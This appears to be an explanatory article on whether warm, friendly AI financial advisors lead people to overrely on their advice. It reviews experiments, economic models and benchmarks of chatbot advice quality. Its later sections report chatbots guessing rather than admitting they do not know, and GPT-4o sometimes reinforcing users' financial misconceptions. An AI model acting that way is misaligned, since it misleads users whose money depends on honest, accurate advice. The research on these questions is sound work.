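# Warm AI personas and overreliance in financial decisions

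## What is a warm AI advisor, and when do people rely on it too much?

An AI financial advisor is a computer program that gives people information or recommendations about money, such as how to budget, which fund to buy or which debt to repay first. Many of these programs now have a name and a friendly, conversational way of speaking. An advisor is warm, in the psychological sense, if its user sees it as friendly and well-meaning. Designers create that impression by using training, prompting or interface design to give the system a persona, which is a consistent character and way of speaking. A friendly manner makes software more approachable, which is useful when people find the subject dull or frightening. It may also lead them to follow advice more readily than its quality warrants, and in finance the user bears the cost of a mistake.

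### Four kinds of system

A robo-advisor is an automated service that uses a client's answers to a form to build a portfolio, and often manages it afterwards. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) distinguish these services from advice-only systems, which make a recommendation and leave the customer to choose and act. The difference matters for the study of reliance because a robo-advisor's client may make only one large decision, to hand over the money, after which the program makes most of the others, while the user of an advice-only system decides whether to follow each recommendation.

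Scripted bank assistants can hold a limited conversation, but they don't write their own replies. The best known is Erica, which Bank of America launched in 2018. Clients had used it more than 3.2 billion times by March 2026, according to Bank of America (2026). Erica does not run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT that generates new text in reply to each message. According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the software matches each request to one of more than 700 "intents", the bank's term for curated answers and workflows. If a customer types that she wants to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch, Erica finds Jorge among her contacts, fills in the amount and memo, and asks her to confirm. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, told American Banker that an error rate of even 2% would be unacceptable.

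Erica nonetheless has a persona. It has a woman's name and tells jokes, which are humanlike cues (design features that suggest a person). Bank of America's customer page *Erica®, your virtual financial assistant, is here for you* states that Erica is "not an actual person" but calls it "she" a few lines later. The page also rules out investment advice. A humanlike manner therefore does not require a language model, and findings about language models can't be assumed to apply to Erica. Bank of America (2026) announced that a similarly named tool, EricaAssist, gained generative AI in July, but that tool serves the bank's employees.

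Chatbot advisors usually use language models. They discuss or recommend financial choices in unscripted text, and the user makes the decision. Financial firms have been cautious about offering them to customers. American Banker reported in January 2026 that US banks with such assistants had not yet released them to the public because they feared errors. Researchers can build their own, as Greubel and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which they presented to some participants as a service of their bank.

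General-purpose chatbots now offer financial advice too. More than 200 million people a month bring money questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), which introduced a feature that lets American subscribers link their bank and investment accounts. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts, and OpenAI says it is no replacement for professional advice. Anthropic followed in November with *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), which promises "straight answers from the accounts you connect". Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, reports that this connection is also read-only, so Claude cannot move or invest money. Because both products can only advise, their bad advice can cause harm only through the decisions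 users make.

A sample conversation in OpenAI's announcement shows how closely tone and advice can mix. Asked for a savings plan, ChatGPT offers a practical one "rather than a harsh budget" and declines to cut "every small pleasure". The reply is kind about the user's spending, but it also recommends keeping some of it. A user who liked the reply could not easily tell whether they liked the tone or the advice.

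### Warmth, competence and trust

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) takes the concepts of warmth and competence from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge others on these two dimensions. Competence here means the impression that someone is able. An advisor can score high on one dimension and low on the other. In finance, chatty, informal language may make an advisor seem friendlier but less professional.

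*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust rests on judging the advisor to be capable and reliable, while affective trust rests on feeling cared for. A client who has compared a program's past recommendations with the results has grounds for cognitive trust. If she feels that the program understands her worries about debt, she has affective trust, regardless of how well its past recommendations turned out.

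The design alone does not determine either impression. Two people can look at the same interface and find it humanlike to different degrees, so Reani and colleagues base their model on perceived humanlikeness rather than on the cues themselves. They argue that perception reflects differences in temperament and experience, and that findings about it apply better to products with a different mix of names, faces and phrases. However, experimenters cannot randomly assign perceptions as they can cues, and people who find a chatbot humanlike may have been more trusting to begin with. A bank deciding how its assistant should speak also needs to know what effects the cues have, because the cues are what it controls.

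Trust, of either kind, is a state of mind, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on advice. The two often go together, but one user may rate a chatbot highly and still look up the fees before buying, while another may doubt the recommendation and follow it anyway because checking takes an evening. Reani and colleagues tested their model on 1,256 people who used a financial decision-support system, and the outcome they modelled was how risky it seemed to follow the advice. This perceived risk is much closer to a decision than a rating of how much people like the advisor, but it is still a judgement about following advice. A study that measures only this judgement doesn't show how many people would have put money behind the advice.

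### Right and wrong advice, followed or not

Whether reliance is a mistake depends on the advice. There are four cases.

| | The user follows the advice | The user does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. The table includes underreliance because it can be as expensive as overreliance. For example, someone who ignores a correct warning about a high-fee fund pays the fee every year.

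Overreliance can also mean a habit of following a source more than its accuracy justifies. A person who always follows an advisor that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes act on a wrong answer. Each of those choices, taken singly, counts as overreliance, but the habit may be sensible if checking takes a lot of time or money and the errors are small.

In finance, it is also hard to define "right" advice, because whether an investment makes or loses money doesn't reliably show whether it was a sound choice. One solution is to use a dominated product, which leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative whatever the market does. Greubel and colleagues offered participants two funds that tracked the same virtual index but charged different fees. For nearly any amount invested, one fund paid out more in every possible market, so the researchers could identify wrong advice without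 waiting for the outcome or knowing participants' risk tolerance.

Suppose people follow 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice from a plain-spoken advisor. A warm persona might raise these figures to 85% and 55%. People would then follow more advice overall, but the gap would stay at 30 points, and they would be as good as before at telling right advice from wrong. Alternatively, the persona might raise only the second figure, to 55%. The gap would then halve, and people would be worse at telling right advice from wrong. An experiment that gave only wrong advice would find the same 15-point rise in both cases and could not distinguish them. In an experiment that gave only right advice, the persona would seem helpful in the first case and seem to have no effect in the second.

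A full test therefore varies both tone and correctness. Some people get a warm advisor and others a neutral one, and each advisor is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Yazan and colleagues did this with 199 participants and six multiple-choice questions, mostly on general knowledge. Each participant saw three right and three wrong answers from a chatbot, and could search the web or consult other sources. To keep the content constant, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. They then gave every warm version the opening "Amazing question!", emotional wording with emojis, and a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

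When the chatbot was wrong, the estimated odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one, a statistically significant difference (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result. But the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, at about 1.9 times the odds, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Their combined model doesn't test whether the two effects differ. The results look more like a general rise in compliance than a loss of judgement, although a study of 199 people can't rule out some loss of judgement.

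The same experiment shows why trust should be measured separately. The analysis controlled for how much participants said they trusted chatbots in general, so even among people who reported equal trust, those using a warm chatbot agreed more with wrong answers. This may understate the effect of tone, because participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, and a warm one could already have raised their ratings. Participants who reported more trust were more often correct when the chatbot was right and less often correct when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out across all the questions, so trust seemed unrelated to overall accuracy.

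Two features of the design are reasons to interpret the results cautiously. Participants rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm too (4.78 on average, against 5.66 for the warm version), so the study compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. The reward for each question was also only 10 pence, far less than people have at stake in a decision about their pension.

Financial experiments often vary either the advisor's warmth or the quality of its advice, but not both. Greubel and colleagues varied which fund their chatbot promoted. Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one. Participants followed both good and bad advice in a choice involving real money. However, the experiment did not vary the chatbot's tone, so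 these large effects cannot be attributed to warmth.

### When does more following do harm?

If a persona makes people follow more advice of every kind, whether they end up better or worse off is a matter of arithmetic. Take an invented case in which following right advice gains £100, following wrong advice loses £300, and ignoring advice changes nothing. If the advisor is right with probability *p*, each piece of advice that a user follows is worth on average

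100*p* − 300(1 − *p*) pounds.

This is zero when *p* = 300/(100 + 300), or 75%. Following the advice makes money on average only if the advisor's accuracy is above that break-even point, so people can lose money on average by following an advisor that is right more often than not.

Suppose next that users cannot tell right advice from wrong, so they follow 60% of each, and that a warm tone raises this to 75%. If the advisor is right 80% of the time, following a piece of advice gains the user £20 on average, so the warm tone raises the average result per piece of advice given from £12 to £15. If the advisor is right 70% of the time, following a piece of advice costs the user £20 on average, and the result worsens from −£12 to −£15. Only the advisor's accuracy differs between the two cases. At 80% accuracy, users were relying on the advisor too little, and the warm tone moved them in the right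 direction.

Users who can partly tell right advice from wrong do better overall, but extra compliance has the same effect on them. The people in the earlier example, who follow 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, gain £13 on average when the advisor is 70% accurate. Adding 15 points to both figures cuts this to £10. At 80% accuracy, the same increase raises their gain from £32 to £35. A tone that raised only the following of wrong advice, from 40% to 55%, would cut their gain at 80% accuracy from £32 to £23, and would reduce their gain at any accuracy below 100%.

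The threshold also depends on the stakes. If wrong advice lost only £100, the break-even accuracy would be 50%, and even a fairly mediocre advisor would do good by being persuasive. If it lost £900, the break-even accuracy would be 90%. Advice on taking out a mortgage therefore needs to be much more accurate than advice on cancelling a subscription, but a chatbot may discuss both in the same cheerful voice.

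An advisor's average accuracy isn't enough to go on either, because accuracy can vary by subject. Suppose a chatbot is right about budgeting 90% of the time and about tax 60% of the time, with the original stakes and half of its questions on each subject. Its overall accuracy is 75%, the break-even point, so the 15-point rise in following its advice has no effect on the average user. But with that rise, users gain an average of £9 per budgeting question and lose an average of £9 per tax question.

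## Why might a friendly manner change what people do with their money?

A friendly tone could make people follow more advice because they take the advisor to be honest or competent, because they feel calmer about the risk, or because they find it awkward to doubt something that has been nice to them. Each reason calls for a different remedy. For example, telling people that a friendly chatbot earns a commission should weaken the effect if they follow its advice because they think it has no motive to mislead them. The disclosure may change very little if they follow the advice because the chatbot makes investing less frightening.

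### Friendliness as a sign of good intentions

The stereotype content model began as a theory about social groups. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that people see a group as warm or cold depending on whether it competes with them, and as competent or not depending on its status. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, reviews evidence that people judge individuals on the same two dimensions. People meeting a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well, and then whether he can act on his intentions. Warmth concerns intentions, so it covers sincerity and trustworthiness as well as friendliness.

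People judge warmth quickly and give it a lot of weight. After seeing a face for a tenth of a second, they judge its trustworthiness more reliably than its competence. In a study of 200 trait words that Fiske and colleagues cite, warmth and competence together explained 97% of the variation in overall evaluations, and warmth counted for more (0.58 against 0.42). A bank's customer may therefore take an AI's cheerful greeting as evidence of honesty, although a firm can program one whatever its interests are.

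The same review gives a reason to expect a weak effect. People know that almost anyone can be nice when it suits them, so they infer little about character from friendly acts and much more from unkind or dishonest ones. Finding a single hidden fee could therefore make users distrust an assistant even after many pleasant conversations.

An experiment could test this explanation by varying both the chatbot's tone and what users know about its incentives. If users take friendliness as a sign of good intentions, it should affect them much less once they have learned that the firm earns more from the recommended fund. The same prediction follows from the original model, because an advisor on commission competes with the client for the client's money.

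### Does friendly also mean able?

Friendliness might also make an advisor seem more competent. People expect an individual's qualities to be consistently good or bad, a tendency called the halo effect. Fiske and colleagues report a modest positive correlation between individuals' perceived warmth and perceived competence. They also describe a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave students lists of a person's traits that included either "warm" or "cold". An intelligent person seemed wise if warm and sly if cold. So even if friendliness doesn't make an advisor seem more skilled, it may change whether people expect the advisor to use that skill for or against them.

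If friendliness creates a halo effect, people should rate a friendly advisor as more able than a neutral one that gives identical advice. The difference should shrink once they have seen both advisors' track records, since they no longer have to guess how able each one is.

The opposite prediction is also plausible in finance, where Reani and colleagues suggest that a machine-like style may convey more competence than an informal one. A warm persona would then raise affective trust but lower cognitive trust. Stereotypes of groups show the same trade-off. In every society that Fiske and colleagues discuss, people see the old as nice but not smart and the rich as smart but not nice. It is unclear whether this trade-off applies to a chatbot called David, because users may judge it as an individual or as one more machine. People tend to help groups that they see as warm but incompetent, but also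 to neglect them. Users might therefore like an advisor with that image but ignore its advice, and so rely on it too little when it was right.

The experiment by Reani and colleagues supports neither prediction. They randomly varied their financial chatbot's picture, name and communication style, and found no significant effect of any cue or combination of cues on either kind of trust. Participants who perceived the chatbot as more humanlike did trust it more, but that is only a correlation. The test was also weak, because switching from a machine-like to a humanlike style raised perceived humanlikeness by only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, which leaves little room for an effect on trust.

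### Social habits with machines

Theories about how people judge each other apply to chatbots only if people respond to machines in similar ways. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported experiments in which people responded this way. Participants used social rules to evaluate computers, such as the rule that praise of others is more valid than self-praise. In the experiment that became the standard example, people were, in effect, polite to a computer, evaluating it more favourably when it asked the questions itself than when they answered the same questions on another computer or on paper.

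Nass's participants were experienced computer users, so their behaviour probably didn't depend on mistaking the machine for a person. If the same is true of chatbot users, a notice that the advisor is an AI system should do little to reduce the effect of its manner. The theory may be out of date, however. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, rejects it for the kind of machine Nass used to develop it. People may stop treating a technology socially once they are used to it, so the effects of a chatbot's manner could also fade. But chatbots hold conversations, unlike the desktop computers of 1992, so the effects may last longer.

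Conversation itself may build trust. Hildebrand and Bergner (2020), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, draw on research in which strangers talked for 12 minutes, and pairs who took turns liked each other more and felt closer than pairs who did not. Small acknowledgements such as "Got it!" add to the effect because they suggest that the other party is listening. Hildebrand and Bergner predict that a robo-advisor that asks its questions in a dialogue will earn more affective trust than one that presents a form. Clients should then be more likely to believe that the firm acts in their interest and to accept the portfolio it recommends.

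Their conversational advisors differ from the usual online form in several ways, including turn-taking, informal language and humanlike design. An experimenter could separate the effect of turn-taking from that of friendly wording by testing a form and a dialogue, each in a plain and a friendly version. If turn-taking builds the trust, the plain dialogue should earn more of it than the friendly form.

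Politeness could lead people to rely more on a friendly chatbot's advice even if they don't trust it more. Turning down a recommendation suggests that the advisor is wrong or has bad motives, and people may not like doing that to an advisor that has been kind to them. A questionnaire about trust would not measure this discomfort, which should disappear if users make the final choice later, on a separate page where the chatbot cannot reply.

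A friendly manner may also lead people to check the advice less, either because they feel no need or because checking seems rude. Researchers can measure this by recording whether users open the fee table or search for a second opinion. If less checking is the whole explanation, showing every user the fees before they choose should remove the difference between the choices people make with a warm advisor and with a neutral one.

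### Feeling safer about risk

People often judge how risky something is by how they feel about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. An investor who feels good about her advisor might therefore think a fund is safer than she otherwise would. Researchers can test this by presenting the same fund and figures in two different tones, then asking people how risky the fund seems and how much they would invest in it.

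Reani and colleagues measured perceived risk, and their results give this explanation little support. Participants with more cognitive trust saw less risk in following the advice. When the researchers controlled for cognitive trust and perceived humanlikeness, participants with more affective trust saw slightly more risk, but this link was no longer significant once financial knowledge was also controlled for. The researchers nevertheless imply in their abstract that both kinds of trust reduce perceived risk.

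Economists have a more developed theory of reassurance. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) seeks to explain why many people keep paying for actively managed funds, even though the average one trails a passive strategy by about 0.65 percentage points a year after fees. Some studies put the shortfall at 2 points once advisors' fees are included. The paper argues that clients are buying peace of mind, much as patients want a doctor they trust even for routine treatment. In this account, trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and "schmoozing" rather than past performance. It makes clients less anxious about taking risk, and is not mainly confidence that the manager won't steal their money.

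In the model, a client divides her savings between a safe asset and a risky one. If she puts a share *x* into the risky asset, her benefit over keeping everything safe is

*x*(*R* − *f*) − (*a*/2)*x*²*σ*.

Here *R* is the risky asset's expected return above the safe rate, *f* is the manager's fee, *σ* is the variance of the return, and *a* is the client's anxiety about taking risk with this manager. The gain rises in proportion to *x*, but the discomfort rises with its square, so there is a best share to invest:

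*x* = (*R* − *f*)/(*aσ*).

Suppose the risky asset is expected to earn 6 percentage points a year more than cash, with a variance of 0.04, and the fee is 1 point. A client with an anxiety of 5 invests 25% of her savings. If a more reassuring manager halves her anxiety, she invests 50%. On savings of £10,000, her expected gain over cash, after fees, rises from £125 to £250 a year, and the manager's income rises from £25 to £50.

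One might expect managers to charge more for greater reassurance. In the model, though, the fee does not depend on *a* at all. Two managers compete for clients, half of whom trust one more and half the other, and each settles on a fee of

*f* = [*θ*/(1 + *θ*)] × *R*/2,

where *θ* measures how widely clients vary in their relative trust in the two managers. If everyone trusts both equally, *θ* is 0 and competition drives the fee to zero. At the maximum, *θ* = 1, each manager takes a quarter of the expected excess return, or 1.5 points in the example. What a manager can charge for is the extra anxiety that clients would feel if they moved to the rival.

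For chatbots, this suggests that a friendly tone shared by every bank's assistant would encourage more risk-taking without raising fees. If customers became so attached to one bank's persona that they felt less safe with another bank's assistant, the first bank could charge more.

### When reassurance helps the client

The model gives the strongest economic argument for a warm advisor. Gennaioli and colleagues show that clients are better off with trusted managers than without them, even though the managers' portfolios trail the market after fees, because an anxious saver would otherwise keep her money in cash. They cite a study by Chalmers and Reuter that fits this account. Among retirement savers whose characteristics made them likely to use an advisor, those who used one held riskier portfolios than those who did not. Their portfolios' beta, a measure of how strongly a portfolio moves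 with the market, was 0.4 higher.

This benefit depends on what the client would have done alone. Gennaioli and colleagues assume that nobody invests in the risky asset without a manager, but someone who would have bought a cheap index fund unaided may pay a fee and gain nothing from the reassurance. Their calculation also counts relief from anxiety as a real benefit. They accept that misplaced trust may lead clients to take too much risk, but argue that it may still leave them better off if it gives them access to higher expected returns.

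Weber, Germann and Loos tested part of the theory in a laboratory in *Trust and Delegated Investing*. Participants first played a trust game, which measured each player's trustworthiness by how much they returned. Acting as investors, participants then took substantially more risk with more trustworthy managers, even when those managers cost more. This supports the claim that trust increases risk-taking. But these investors had evidence of how a manager had behaved with money, which a chatbot's friendly manner doesn't provide, so the experiment doesn't show whether manner alone can create the same trust.

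Trust is more dangerous when clients hold mistaken beliefs about returns. In an extension of the model, fees depend on the return over cash that clients expect from an asset. The manager's profit from the asset rises with the square of that expected return, because optimistic clients both invest more and pay a higher rate. If clients wrongly expect a fashionable technology fund to beat cash by 9 points instead of 6, the manager earns 2.25 times as much from it. A trusted manager therefore has a reason to go along with the mistake. Competition does not solve this, because a manager who corrects clients loses income from the people who trust him most.

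### What human advisors do with trust

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors to financial advisors to test whether the advisors would correct their clients' mistakes. Some actors had portfolios that chased past returns, a mistake that can make an advisor money. Others held a lot of their employer's stock or very low-fee index funds, from which an advisor earns little. The advisors generally failed to correct mistaken beliefs, and often reinforced those that were in their own interest. They recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients who arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

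Schoar (2015) gave further figures from the study, which covered more than 250 visits in the Boston area. Advisors pushed clients strongly towards active funds in half of the sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

The published summaries don't include ratings of how friendly each advisor was, so they don't show whether the warmer advisors gave worse advice. They still give clients a reason to check the fees even when they have a good relationship with their advisor. Advisors who give good advice may also need some charm to get clients to follow it. Gennaioli and colleagues cite research in which investors ignored unbiased advice, although this does not prove that a friendlier advisor would have persuaded them.

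The audit found that advisors with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first, gave better advice. According to Schoar, they were less likely than ordinary brokers to move clients out of index funds or reinforce the clients' mistakes. The duty may have improved their advice, or more conscientious people may have chosen to work under it.

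## How good is AI financial advice, and how good do people think it is?

Human advisors often give poor advice, and chatbots may too. Few financial questions have a single correct answer, so researchers have compared chatbots' recommendations with economic theory and with professional planners' rules of thumb. They have also checked whether the advice changes when it shouldn't, such as when only the client's gender is different.

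### A lifetime of following a chatbot

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, estimated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's financial advice for their whole lives. They asked 1,000 American adults to write to an AI advisor, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest, and kept the messages from 952 of them. They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings and retire at 65. For every year of each simulated life, a program chose a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then drew the year's pay, job losses and market returns at random.

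The benchmark was life cycle theory, which economists use to determine how people should save and invest over a lifetime of uncertain income. The respondents' own finances were far from what the theory recommends. A third owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Among the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice, nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. They also held a smaller proportion of shares after about 45, as the theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

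These gains depend on people following the advice every year. If the respondents had acted on a single reply, the proportion owning shares would have risen by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The study does not cover how many people would follow the advice at all.

GPT-5.2 did worse when circumstances changed. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by a similar percentage, even though they had sizeable savings. In the economists' model, spending barely falls after a job loss. GPT-5.2 also tended to explain where to put new savings without telling people to rebalance their existing investments, so their portfolios drifted with the market.

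Choukhmane and colleagues then calculated how patient someone would have to be to choose what the model advised. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, *β*, which gives well-being *t* years from now a weight of *β*ᵗ. It is normally a little below 1, but the advice implied a *β* of 1.034. At that value, well-being 40 years away would count about 3.8 times as much as well-being today (1.034⁴⁰ ≈ 3.8). The researchers suggest that the model may set high savings targets because people usually fall short of them. If so, users who follow the advice exactly are the most likely to save too much.

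The quality of the advice also depended on the prompt. When the researchers supplied every relevant fact about a person and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in life cycle planning, *β* fell to 0.99 and spending dropped less after a job loss. But the respondents' own descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% of them mentioned a dollar amount. A test that uses expert prompts can therefore make a chatbot look more accurate than it is for ordinary users.

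Some groups wrote messages that led to worse outcomes than others. Using only messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong reduced average wealth at 60 by 4.1%, or $46,000, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. Messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth, or $100,000, because GPT-5.2 recommended saving less in response.

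### Two benchmarks, two verdicts

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) gave three hypothetical cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. One was a 67-year-old retiree who wanted to know how much of their savings to withdraw each year. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* reports that all seven chatbots recommended 4%, and treats this as sound because it matches traditional planning advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave similar advice, with more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals at or below 4% of savings. They consider this a fault because almost nobody in their life cycle model would withdraw so little.

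So the same answer can be right by professional convention but too cautious by economic theory. Greubel and colleagues used a dominated fund, which avoids this problem.

The chatbots agreed less about saving and investing. The second case was about how much a 30-year-old with a $100,000 income, an unemployed spouse and two children should keep for emergencies. Claude recommended $37,500, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots did on average. In the third case, someone in the same circumstances wanted to invest $300,000 at low risk, and Gemini suggested seeing a professional instead of giving an amount.

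Cude and colleagues then changed only the person's race or gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people, and Meta AI recommended portfolios with fewer shares for women than for men. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent identical messages to GPT-5.2 five times, the proportion of shares it recommended typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation).

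A simulation with thousands of queries can separate a small effect from this noise. Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The female label lowered the recommended share of diversified equities by 0.54 percentage points in a single year. Messages written by women lowered it by another 0.96 points, regardless of label. GPT-5.2 therefore treated women differently, but differences in what people asked had a larger effect. Race labels had no detectable effect on its investment advice. The estimates for saving were too imprecise to rule out differences like those in the Georgia study.

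### One answer can decide the portfolio

A good advisor considers a client's age, income, debts and plans as well as risk tolerance. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether four OpenAI models do this. They invented 1,000 clients whose characteristics were almost uncorrelated, to separate the effects of each one, and asked each model to build a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models that predicted the recommended allocations from the clients' characteristics. The table gives the proportion of predictive weight that came from stated risk tolerance for the allocation to shares.

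| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo measure how narrow a decision is by squaring each characteristic's share of the weight and adding up the squares. The total is 1 if a single characteristic decides everything. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares it was 0.78, nearly all of it from risk tolerance (0.882² = 0.778). Web search made portfolios more diversified, but with the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

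Ross and Lo object that risk tolerance measures only a client's willingness to take risk, while the legal standard of suitability also covers her capacity to bear losses. A 70-year-old who needs her savings next year may call herself an aggressive investor, and a model that relies on that description could put far too much into shares. One could reply that willingness should count for a lot because it is the client's money. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client, and they note that Fieberg and colleagues had earlier regarded the same pattern as broadly appropriate.

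That reply is weaker if people don't know their own risk tolerance. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked the same households about their risk tolerance in 2007 and 2009. The question had four possible answers, and 41% of households changed theirs. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, once with each year's answer and all other facts unchanged. Where the answer had changed, the recommended proportion of shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking a model the same question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

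Some movement is reasonable, since a changed answer may reflect a changed attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a standard formula from the theory of psychological testing. Let *ρ* be the correlation between people's two answers, which serves as a measure of reliability, and let *R*² be the proportion of the variation in answers that the household's other circumstances predict. When an answer moves by one level, the best estimate of the client's real attitude moves by

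*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²)/(1 − *R*²).

In the survey, *ρ* was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, so *λ* is 0.26/0.79, or about a third. An advisor should therefore treat a one-level change in a client's answer as a change of about a third of a level in the client's attitude. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this benchmark implies. The result assumes, among other things, that changed answers are mostly noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. If the true reliability were 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the benchmark and the other six models would overreact by 30% to 50%.

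Human advisors may have the same weakness, but Bakshi and colleagues cite research by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice. When the models were told that the answers were unreliable, they put 22% of the portfolio in shares, instead of 4%, even for clients who had refused all financial risk. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better. When a scripted client replied that she had picked the wrong answer, the average unwanted change fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still responded fully when she said that the change was deliberate, though real clients may answer less clearly.

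The choice of chatbot also affects risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama leaned towards caution by default, while GPT was moderately aggressive and the least consistent. A user who asks one chatbot once gets a single figure and sees none of this variation. The tone of the reply gives her no reason to suspect that a slightly different answer to one question would have moved a quarter of her savings.

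### Guessing, and going along with the user

Users can check an answer more easily if the chatbot tells them when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses a test of factual knowledge to measure how often models guess instead of saying they don't know. Its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

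These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not error rates. Suppose one model knows 70% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest, so it answers about 18% of all questions wrongly. Another knows only 40% but guesses on 11% of the rest, so it answers about 7% wrongly and declines to answer 53%. The second model is safer for someone who never checks its answers, though the first is more useful to someone who always does. Financial advice also requires judgement, which neither figure measures, but a wrong contribution limit or tax rate can spoil an otherwise sensible plan.

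A chatbot may also leave a user's own mistake uncorrected. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people to rate their belief in ten common misconceptions about money on a scale from −100 to 100, without telling them that the statements were wrong. In the main comparison of 721 participants after exclusions, one group discussed the misconception they believed most strongly with a version of GPT-4o instructed to correct it. Their belief in it fell by 49 points more than that of people who did an unrelated task. This figure may be too high because the researchers excluded 24% of the chatbot group, partly for conversations that strayed off topic, and at most 5% of any other group.

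Another group talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed only to discuss the belief. Their average belief changed no more than it did after the unrelated task, but 27.6% of them became at least 5 points more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Having people write down their own reasons for the belief, without a chatbot, had about half this effect. GPT-4o was inconsistent, agreeing with some of the misconceptions on one occasion and disagreeing with them on another. It is an old model, and newer ones may challenge misconceptions more.

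In an earlier experiment by Ross and colleagues, participants with below-average financial sophistication, who were less able to spot a mistake, found the corrective chatbot more credible and changed their minds more than those with above-average sophistication. This helped them because the chatbot was right. No group talked to a chatbot that argued for something false, so the research doesn't show whether they would have believed that too.

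### What people believe about the advice

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for *The Mills Review*, an inquiry into AI in consumer finance. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16% of respondents used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of all respondents, 26% thought tools like ChatGPT gave reliable financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who had used AI for finance. Good experiences may have raised users' opinion of AI, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to try it.

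Most respondents (57%) trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 20% trusted it to admit when it did not know something. Guessing rates differ widely among leading models, so this scepticism is much more justified for some than for others. The FCA also found that, among regular AI users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, 63% considered its financial information reliable and 39% thought they could complain if its advice went wrong. Among regular users who did not trust it in this way, the figures were 27% and 18%.

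Most people who had used AI to choose a financial product said they had checked its advice. For investments, 78% said they had compared the advice with other information and 18% said they had followed it. For credit cards, the figures were 62% and 25%. These answers don't measure reliance. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and few said they had ignored the advice, so many must have used it in some way that they did not call following. People may also overstate how carefully they check.

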